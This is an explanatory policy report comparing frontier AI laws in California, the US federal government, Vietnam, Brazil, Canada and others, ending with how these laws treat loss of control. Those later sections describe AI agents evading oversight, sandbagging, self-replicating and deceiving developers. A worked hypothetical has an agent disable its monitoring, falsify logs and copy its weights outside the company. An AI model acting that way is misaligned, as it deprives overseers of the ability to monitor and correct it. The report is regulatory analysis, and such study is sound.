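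The bill leaves the percentage blank. Suppose the legislature chose 40%, and a company had a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, of which roughly 10²⁷ could go to research, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a reporting trigger, the company could do an eleventh run as long as it filed similar paperwork for each model above the threshold. The cap would limit it to ten runs, or fewer if it also ran experiments.

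Because the cap is a share, the amount of research it allows grows with the company's total number of chips. If the company doubled its chips and used the extra ones mainly to serve customers, it could do twice as much research as before. A rival with the same number of chips but few customers would have to leave some idle, rent them out or use them for safety work. So the cap favours companies with large commercial businesses, which seems odd for a safety law. An absolute limit would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose a number and keep revising it.

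SB 27 adds a waiting period, whose length is also still blank. During this period, which would begin when a model's weights last changed, the developer could test the model, train it further, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. A three-month wait, for example, would slow the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of each model to build its successor. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. From July, the Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

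The most detailed criticism comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they consider the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold a serious loophole. Models below it are exempt from both limits, so a company could do its research with smaller models. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could match one that took nearly 6 × 10²⁵ a year earlier. It might well outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would still allow. Exempting smaller models does little harm in a reporting rule, where the worst outcome is a missing report, but in a rule meant to slow research it lets companies continue by staying below the threshold.

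Lifland and colleagues also see problems with measurement. Each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and one with many kinds of chip could assign them to make its research share look as small as possible. Independent verification of the companies' compute reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model and pass the results back. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, but still think the bill could gain up to a year in an optimistic case.

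Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports both bills. He says he wouldn't have supported a bill like SB 27 a year ago but changed his mind because recursive self-improvement may now be less than a year away. Readers who doubt that timeline have much less reason to accept a cap with so many gaps. AB 1 is easier to defend because independent evaluators and quick incident reports would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

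Neither bill is close to becoming law. The session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. California statutes normally take effect the following January unless two thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent, so SB 27 would have to pass unusually quickly and with unusually broad support to meet its April date. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both bills, which improves their chances.

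### The federal proposals

Four federal proposals would put some of these duties into national law. None had done so by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10²⁶ operations, adjustable by rule; extra tiers by company size | Published framework and incident reports; licensed outside verifiers for the largest developers | State attorneys general may opt in to receive incident reports | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
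| Great American AI Act | California's definition | A federal framework for frontier developers | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Federal evaluation before release | No express override | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Periodic outside evaluation; government can block release | Power to stop a model would sit with the Commerce Department | Draft for lobbying, reported October 2026 |

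The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws most closely. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as part of their work on the broader Great American AI Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules and license the outside verifiers. That official could also adjust the compute threshold as technology changed. California's SB 53 delegates no such power, so the federal law would be easier to keep current.

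The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would be much stricter. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day if they deployed without doing so. The government would run the tests, whereas developers in the EU, South Korea and California report on their own assessments.

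Anthropic's draft would also let the government stop a release, but on different grounds. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, drawing on an account in Politico. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine the company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as this didn't compromise their independence. A harm test is much harder to apply than a FLOP count before any harm has occurred, and a company would have many grounds to dispute an evaluator's estimate.

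The two bills already before Congress will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committee process would start over.

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer Congress to drop fixed numerical thresholds. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Developers would still need a simple way to know in advance whether they had to submit a model for testing. A compute threshold that officials can change, as in the FRONTIER Act, could provide one.

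### Preemption and the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer preemption from a conflict between the two laws. The draft Great American AI Act includes an express provision. For three years after enactment, it would bar states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that this could conflict with parts of California's new bills. SB 27 is especially exposed because limiting research compute is a very direct way to regulate model development.

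The Trump administration has wanted to preempt state AI laws for some time. Congress dropped a ten-year ban on such laws from a large budget bill in 2025. CSIS reports that in December of that year, Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the prospect of withholding federal money. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

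The states have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three state laws let officials recognise equivalent or stricter federal rules, which developers can then follow instead. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Such clauses reduce the risk that a court will find a conflict with federal law, but they can't protect a state law from an express federal ban.

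Whether preemption would weaken safety rules depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with California's duties and the FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would probably improve on SB 53, since it would cover the whole country. A three-year ban on state rules with a minimal federal framework would stop AB 1 and SB 27 during the years their supporters consider most dangerous.

### The White House accord

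The federal government has meanwhile relied on agreements with companies. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models before release. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that the order that introduced the term left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

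Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

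Even so, the accord doesn't create a legal tier. A legal tier covers every developer that meets its criteria, including future ones, while the accord applies only to companies that sign it. A signatory can also abandon its commitments without violating a frontier AI statute. At most, it might face a claim under general consumer or securities law if it misled customers or investors about those commitments. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can sue a large developer that abandons its published framework without openly revising it, even if the fine is small.

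## Laws that classify uses instead of models: Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Canada

Under a law that classifies AI systems by use, a provider identifies what its system is for, checks that use against a list or legal test, and takes on the corresponding duties. This suits a tool with one job, such as software that reads X-rays, much better than a general-purpose model. The same general-purpose model can read X-rays, write poems and help plan a cyberattack, so the law has no particular use to classify until somebody builds a product on the model.

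A legislature can regulate AI once it is part of a product, or it can write separate rules for general-purpose models. Vietnam wrote such rules twice in 2025 and then removed them. Brazil's bill and Canada's lapsed bill included some, while Kazakhstan's law has none.

### Vietnam's short-lived class for large systems

The National Assembly of Vietnam (2025) passed an early set of AI rules on 14 June 2025, as one chapter of a law on the digital technology industry. Article 43 created a class of high-risk systems, defined by their use, and a class of AI systems "with significant impacts". The second class covered multi-purpose systems whose user numbers, parameter counts and data volumes were all "large".

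This was close to a compute threshold without a number, since training compute grows with both parameters and training data. But the law didn't define "large", and it left the government to set detailed requirements for each sector. A developer with a 30-billion-parameter model and a few hundred thousand users couldn't have told from the law whether its system was in the class.

The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026. Vietnam's new AI law repealed it on 1 March, so the class existed for 59 days. The repeal was part of an effort to combine the country's AI rules in one statute, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam's New AI Law* (2026).

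### The model tier in the October 2025 draft

An early draft of Vietnam's new law included a full model tier, which the final law lacks. The draft, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 10 October 2025, put AI systems into four risk levels (unacceptable, high, medium and low) and had a separate section on general-purpose models. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025), a law firm summary, described the rules for these models as based on EU concepts. They closely resemble the EU's rules, down to a definition of systemic risk that refers to "high-impact capabilities" and harm that spreads through the value chain.

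Every developer or provider of a general-purpose model would have had to assess the model's risks, publish basic information about its abilities and safeguards, keep technical documentation, and give firms that build on the model the information they need to obey the law. Developers and providers would also have had to monitor the model and make its output identifiable as AI-generated. Open-source models would have been exempt from the risk assessment and the duty to inform other firms, unless they posed systemic risk.

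A model would have had systemic risk if it met any one of these conditions:

- it had high-impact capabilities and significantly affected many systems, economic sectors or users;
- its scale, computing capacity or range of applications exceeded a technical threshold set by the government;
- the National AI Committee, chaired by the prime minister, designated it on qualitative criteria.

The second condition would have let the government set a compute threshold by decree, as South Korea did. Unlike in South Korea, a model below the threshold could still have entered the tier through its capabilities or by designation.

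The provider of a model that met either of the first two conditions would have had to notify the authorities before launch, but could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk. Once a model was in the tier, its provider would have had much the same duties as under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act: standardised evaluations with adversarial testing, risk management, incident reporting and strong cybersecurity. The authorities could have suspended or recalled a model, or banned it from the Vietnamese market.

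An important gap in the Vietnamese draft was its exemption for research, training and testing that took place entirely inside a company and affected nobody outside. The draft would not have covered an unreleased model until it affected someone outside the company, whereas California's law requires large developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally.

### What the legislature removed

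The bill still had all four risk levels when the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented it to the National Assembly on 21 November 2025, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. A later draft, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had three, as did the law the Assembly passed on 10 December. The enacted law no longer has a model tier. It does not define general-purpose models or systemic risk, sets no technical threshold, and gives nobody the power to designate a model.

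The loss of the fourth level matters much less, because Article 7 keeps most of it as a list of prohibited acts. The list is somewhat shorter than the October draft's and no longer names social scoring or large facial recognition databases, though it does prohibit AI developers from using data in breach of data protection law, which might cover the databases. The law also leaves administrative penalties to the government, whereas the November bill would have allowed fines of up to 2% of an organisation's revenue in severe cases.

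| | Digital technology law, June 2025 | AI law, draft of October 2025 | AI law, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | AI chapter in force for January and February 2026, then repealed | Never enacted in this form | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Classes of system | High-risk, and "significant impacts" | Four risk levels | Three risk levels |
| Rules for powerful general-purpose models | A class based on users, parameters and data | Basic duties for all, extra duties for systemic risk | None |
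| Technical threshold | None, only the word "large" | For the government to set | None |

Neither the law nor VietNamNet's report on the November session explains why the rules on models were removed. In VGP's translation, the law mentions general-purpose models only in Articles 16 and 18, which call for the state to invest in and prioritize them, alongside language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. This suggests that lawmakers wanted a domestic industry and may have been reluctant to regulate it before it existed, but that is a guess.

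### How the enacted law works

Article 9 defines the three levels. High-risk systems can significantly harm life, health, lawful rights, public interests or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. All other systems are low-risk. The classification takes into account the sector, the number of users and the scale of the system's effects.

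Under Article 10, providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. If they classify a system as medium or high risk, they must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A business that uses the system can rely on the provider's classification, but if the business makes changes that add risk, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system. The ministry can order a new classification or suspend the system if it finds a dishonest declaration.

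The duties increase with the risk level. The provider of a low-risk system has to explain itself to the authorities only when there are signs of a violation. The provider of a medium-risk system must also answer questions about the system's purpose and safeguards during inspections. Articles 13 and 14 require the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before launch. A registered outside body must assess some systems, while the provider can assess others itself. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and let people intervene.

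A provider doesn't have to reveal source code or parameters when it explains a high-risk system to the authorities, but Article 28 lets inspectors demand logs and training data to find the cause of an incident or violation.

Article 12, on incidents, applies at every level. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. The law defines a developer as anyone who designs, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls the technical methods, training data or parameters. Article 12 is therefore the provision most likely to apply to a company that develops a powerful model.

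Decree 142 of 30 April 2026 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours for urgent and uncontrolled incidents and within five working days for other serious ones, according to a summary by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A follow-up report is due within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). These deadlines are fairly strict. New York's frontier AI law also sets a 72-hour deadline, but only for companies with very large models.

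### Whether later decrees restore a model tier

Decree 142 expressly excludes models from classification, although the government could have used it to bring back some of the October draft. Under Article 6, as quoted in Nam Dương's legal advice column *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* in the newspaper Lao Dong, classification "does not apply to artificial intelligence models" unless they form part of a specific AI system.

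Article 6 also makes the high-risk level depend on a list issued by the prime minister. The law's definition alone could cover any system capable of significant harm to national security, which might well include a product based on a frontier model. But under the decree, a system is high-risk only if it is on the list, however much harm it could do.

The list, Decision 33, took effect on 15 August 2026. It contains 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings, according to law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Many entries depend on whether a person checks the AI's work. For example, a system that decides on loans is high-risk if no credit officer independently approves its decisions, so a bank could take the same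 software out of the high-risk class by adding that approval.

Vietnam's six sectors do not include employment, so the CV-sorting software in the earlier example would probably not be high-risk there, although South Korea's high-impact tier covers recruitment. The six sectors also do not include cybersecurity or biological research, which worry lawmakers who regulate frontier AI.

The prime minister can change the list without a vote in the Assembly, and the number of users is one of the law's criteria. For example, he could probably add general-purpose assistants with more than a million users in Vietnam. Adding every model above 10²⁶ FLOP would be harder, because the list is for systems and the decree excludes models. The government would at least have to amend the decree, and perhaps ask the Assembly to amend the law.

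Even the existing high-risk duties have barely started. Systems operating before the list took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems that start operating within six months of the list also have until 1 March 2027.

### A powerful model before anyone builds on it

Suppose the developer of Model C, the model from the earlier example trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, starts selling access to it in Vietnam. Access is only through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send the model text and receive answers. No customer has yet used the model to build anything on the high-risk list.

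The developer would probably argue that it is supplying a model, not a system. If the ministry agreed, Decree 142 would exempt Model C from classification, and the developer would not have to file anything before launch. But the law defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers outputs from the inputs it receives. A model that runs on the developer's servers, behind user accounts and safety filters, arguably fits that definition.

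It makes little difference who is right, because even if open-ended access to Model C counts as a system, it isn't one of the specific uses on the high-risk list. It would be medium-risk only if it could confuse or manipulate people who don't know they are dealing with AI. Software firms that have paid for access know they are using AI, so the system would probably be low-risk. Atsumi & Sakai warn that the test for medium risk is broad and unclear, so a cautious developer might still choose to notify the ministry.

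A public chatbot based on Model C would be more likely to count as medium-risk. The developer would then have to prepare a file on the chatbot's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards, and send the ministry its classification. But the developer would not have to test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. In the EU, the same model would be presumed to have systemic risk, and its provider would have to evaluate it for such dangers. The October draft would also have required testing, as well as notice to the authorities before launch.

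If a software company uses Model C to build a lending tool that approves loans without a credit officer, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the tool is on the list. It must assess and document the product even though it didn't train the most important component. The October draft would have required Model C's developer to supply the technical information for this, but the enacted law doesn't.

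According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 requires the software company to disclose only information within its lawful access and control. This is fair to the company, but the ministry may never learn how the developer tested Model C. The classification also covers only the lending tool. If another customer uses Model C to answer questions about train times, that product has its own, lower classification.

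Finally, suppose a customer builds an AI agent on Model C and the agent breaks into a hospital's network. Serious incidents include significant harm to cybersecurity, so Article 12 applies even if the agent was low-risk. The provider would have 72 hours to report the break-in if it was urgent and uncontrolled, and the authorities could order the provider to suspend the agent. Vietnam can act against a dangerous product once something has gone wrong or is about to, but it cannot make the developer look for the danger beforehand.

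Enforcement against a foreign developer would be difficult in any case. Atsumi & Sakai note that the decree doesn't make clear whether it covers overseas companies that supply customers in Vietnam directly. The law requires a local contact point only for foreign providers of high-risk systems, so the developer of Model C might not have one. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in early June 2026 that the online portal for notifications and incident reports had not yet opened.

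### Kazakhstan's two scales

Kazakhstan's AI law classifies systems by what would happen if they failed or stopped, and by how autonomous they are. A program that balances the national power grid would be high-risk, even if it was simple, because an outage could cause an emergency. Model C might rank low at first, since few people would suffer if a new chatbot went offline for an afternoon. Its risk level would rise only as hospitals, banks and other important users came to depend on it.

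This test is reasonable for infrastructure, but it doesn't cover the main concern about frontier models, which is what they can do when they work well. For example, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen hasn't malfunctioned, and switching it off would make people safer.

The autonomy scale ranks systems by how much control people have over their decisions. A frontier model that only answers questions in a chat window would rank low because its user makes the decisions. A small model that controls a chemical valve with no manual override would rank at the top. Firms could build products at both ends of the scale from the same model.

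Neither scale is a model tier, because neither depends on a model's capabilities or how its developer trained it. The autonomy scale is more relevant to frontier AI, since a capable model does more damage when nobody can override it. But this law itself doesn't specify what extra duties would apply to a highly autonomous system.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 classifies AI systems by use and adds special rules for general-purpose systems. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Its high-risk class covers uses such as recruitment and medical diagnosis. The Senate's text defines a general-purpose system separately, as one based on a model trained on large-scale data that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including tasks its developer didn't have in mind.

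The developer of such a system would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risks, including any systemic risk. The bill uses this term for possible harm from general-purpose systems that significantly affects fundamental rights. Before commercially releasing a system with systemic risk, the developer would also have to describe the model, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data.

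These duties would apply to Model C before anyone built a high-risk product on it, which makes the bill much closer to the EU's AI Act than Vietnam's law is. But the Senate's text has no compute threshold. It leaves detailed criteria to Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, which it names as the regulator. Until the ANPD set clear criteria, much would depend on the developer's own assessment, and a company has an interest in finding that its system poses no systemic risk. The EU, by contrast, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

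A special committee of the Chamber took up the bill in 2025 but postponed a vote planned for the end of that year. The OECD's database still listed the bill as pending in April 2026. If it is still pending when the Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027, it will not lapse, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that come from the Senate. The deputies could still rewrite the bill's rules on general-purpose systems, and the Senate would then have to consider the changes.

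### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The original text regulated "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. It had no specific rules for systems like ChatGPT, which came out five months later.

In November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to a parliamentary committee. They listed classes of high-impact use, such as employment and healthcare, and added duties for general-purpose systems. They defined general-purpose systems as those designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, including ones that nobody considered during development.

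Before making such a system available, a developer would have had to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable uses, test whether the safeguards worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the system generated text, images or sound, the developer would also have had to try to make the output recognisable as AI-generated. These requirements would have applied to Model C's developer before the model was first sold.

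A small company with a modest chatbot would have had the same duties as the largest laboratories, because the amendments had no compute threshold and no higher tier for the most capable systems. Those duties included risk assessment, which the EU does not require for ordinary general-purpose models.

The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. The committee was still examining it, so Parliament never voted on the general-purpose duties. No AI statute has replaced the bill. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since September 2023.

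## What laws say about loss of control

Vietnam requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can intervene, and California requires developers to report some cases in which a powerful model escapes control. Both laws are about keeping AI under human control, but they do very different jobs. Provisions on control take five legal forms:

1. a human oversight duty, which requires that a person can supervise or override a system in a particular use;
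2. a risk to assess, where a developer must examine in advance whether its model could escape control;
3. an incident to report, where a developer must tell an authority what has gone wrong;
4. a ground for stopping a model, where an authority can order a developer to suspend or withdraw it;
5. a ban, which makes it illegal to build or run a certain kind of system.

Human oversight duties are much the most common, and a country that has one may have none of the others.

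### Why human oversight does not cover the rest

In the earlier example of the lending tool that a software company built on Model C, an oversight duty protects the applicant by ensuring that a credit officer can review a refusal and reverse it. But the officer sees only the tool's loan decisions. If Model C's developer also uses the model as a coding agent internally, and the agent starts copying the model's weights to an outside server, the officer has no way to notice and couldn't stop it by reversing a loan decision.

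Another problem is that the duty applies to a finished product in a particular use, while a model could escape control earlier, during training or internal testing.

Vietnam's law comes close to a general rule. Article 4, in VGP's translation, makes it a principle that people keep the capacity to intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems, whatever their risk level, but Article 14 turns this into a design duty only for high-risk systems. Article 7 prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying human oversight, intervention, and control mechanisms". An employee who switches off a required monitor to save money would break this rule. If an AI agent did the same thing unprompted, the authorities would have to show that somebody at the company was responsible, because the agent is not a person or an organisation.

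### Loss of control as a risk to assess

The EU's AI Act mentions loss of control in a recital but not in its binding articles on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It separately mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals impose no obligations of their own, as the online guide *Recitals* explains, though courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. If a company ignored loss of control, the Commission could cite Recital 110 to argue that the company had neglected its duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks.

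The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more explicit. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible causes separately, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This is better drafting than the recital's, because an investigator doesn't have to determine what a model was trying to do before checking whether engineers were able to shut it down.

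The Code also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Relevant capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research and recognising when it is being evaluated. Relevant tendencies include power-seeking and colluding with other models. A company needs different tests for each, because a model may be able to copy itself without tending to do so.

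Tests for loss of control are harder to trust than most, because a model that can evade oversight may also be able to hide that ability from its testers. Signatories must therefore use methods that minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. They must give testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

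The Code's security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat, requiring signatories to protect themselves against theft and sabotage by their own models as well as by disgruntled staff and spies.

If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, so a careless company could stop early.

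California's binding wording is stronger than the EU's but much less detailed. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must follow the framework it publishes. New York's law has the same clause and requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail".

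### South Korea, Kazakhstan and China

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance AI to identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle, but doesn't name specific risks. A conscientious developer would include loss of control, but one that left it out could argue that the Act doesn't require it, at least until the ministry issues its notice on methods.

Kazakhstan's class of highly autonomous systems is very close to the Code's definition. However, the Code treats a system that people cannot correct as a danger to prevent, while Kazakhstan's law treats it as a product category that a company may choose, subject to any requirements in other laws.

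China's strongest language on loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance that Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and it calls for AI to remain under human control. The same concerns underlie the EU Code's definition of loss of control.

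China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which is binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026, contains the country's first provision on AI in a national cybersecurity statute. The provision commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Because it is addressed to the state, it doesn't require developers to assess or report loss of control, but it could serve as a basis for more specific rules.

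### Loss of control as an incident to report

California's SB 53 has the clearest enacted rule. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques" on its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

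The deception clause also requires that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the risk must still involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer must therefore report a loss of control that injures one person, although its framework needs to address only risks above that threshold.

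Every category except deception requires actual harm. This helps explain why it was uncertain whether the Hugging Face incident involving OpenAI's agents had to be reported. Unless the incident injured somebody or did enormous damage, the duty to report depended on whether the agents had deceived their developer and on what "materially increased" means.

New York and Illinois copied these categories. The Assembly's text of the 2026 amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident for Illinois.

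The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also uses reasonable belief, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026). The reasonable-belief standard is a sensible answer to the dispute over South Korea's draft notice, because a company can't delay its report by investigating slowly.

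The EU's Code treats one form of loss of control, a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, as a "serious cybersecurity breach", but it has no separate category for loss of control. A signatory must report such copying within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. In California, it would have to be reported only if it led to injury or met the conditions of the deception clause.

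Vietnam has the broadest wording. It defines a serious incident as an event during a system's operation that "causes or poses a risk of causing significant harm" to life, property, cybersecurity or several other interests. A near miss can therefore qualify, regardless of how much compute went into the model. South Korea's draft notice instead requires a risk to have turned into actual harm or serious harm to public safety.

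### An agent that switches off its monitoring

Suppose the developer of Model C has more than $500 million in revenue and uses the model as an agent to maintain its internal software. While trying to speed up a slow server, the agent finds that the program recording its actions uses a lot of memory, so it switches the program off. Three hours later, an engineer notices the gap in the records and restores the monitoring. Nobody is hurt, and nothing has left the company's network.

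Under SB 53, the developer almost certainly doesn't have to report this. No one was injured, and the agent didn't try to hide what it did, so the technique is hard to call deceptive.

Suppose the agent also wrote three hours of false records. It has then deceived the developer during ordinary work, but the developer must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that a few false entries about a slow server have nothing to do with mass casualties. A regulator could reply that an agent willing to falsify records here might also do so while working on something dangerous. Both arguments are plausible, but the developer decides first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

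The exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". It would apply if the company had set up the server to see whether the agent would tamper with its monitoring, but not if the company was testing only the agent's programming skill.

Under the EU's Code, both versions would probably count as near misses, in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must consider relevant information about near misses in their risk assessments and include patterns of near misses in a report on a related serious incident, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

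The result is different in a third version, in which the agent copies Model C's weights to a rented server and the engineer deletes the copy before anyone uses it.

| Text | Switches off monitoring | Also falsifies the records | Copies its weights outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | No report | Report within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the deception clause applies |
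| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No report | Same test, within 72 hours | Only if the deception clause applies |
| EU Code, voluntary | Near miss; no separate report | Near miss; no separate report | Report within five days |
| Vietnam, in force | Report if it posed a risk of significant harm | Same test, easier to meet | Probably report |
| South Korea, draft notice | No report | No report | Probably no report without actual harm |

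The table assumes that each law applies to the company and the model. If Model C had taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, SB 53 would only encourage a report, even if the agent had injured someone. Vietnam's law probably would not cover the agent's operation if everything happened in an office in San Francisco.

California's government might still get some information from large developers, which must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A careful company would mention falsified records in these summaries. The public would learn very little, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual public report on incidents, which begins in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

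The statute leaves out most cases in which control failed without causing harm. This is a real weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because these cases show how control fails without anyone being hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

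Companies would object that agents do odd things constantly, and that reporting each one would bury the few that matter. This is a fair objection to requiring individual reports within 72 hours, but a much weaker one to requiring a quarterly count with a short description of the worst cases. Companies may also fear that a report will look like a confession, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another edition of the Code, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

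### Loss of control as a ground for stopping a model

The powers to stop AI that are already in force are based on more general dangers and don't list loss of control as a ground. Vietnam's authorities can order a suspension or recall when handling a serious incident, South Korea's ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, and the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model. A regulator could use any of these powers against a model that had escaped control if it could show the required danger or breach.

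California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but lets the developer decide whether to proceed.

A stop order also works only if the company can still switch the system off. If an agent has copied its weights to servers the company doesn't know about, suspending the official service leaves the copies running. Stop orders are therefore most useful early, but at that stage there may have been only a harmless incident, which few of these laws require anyone to report.

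### The British bill to ban superintelligence

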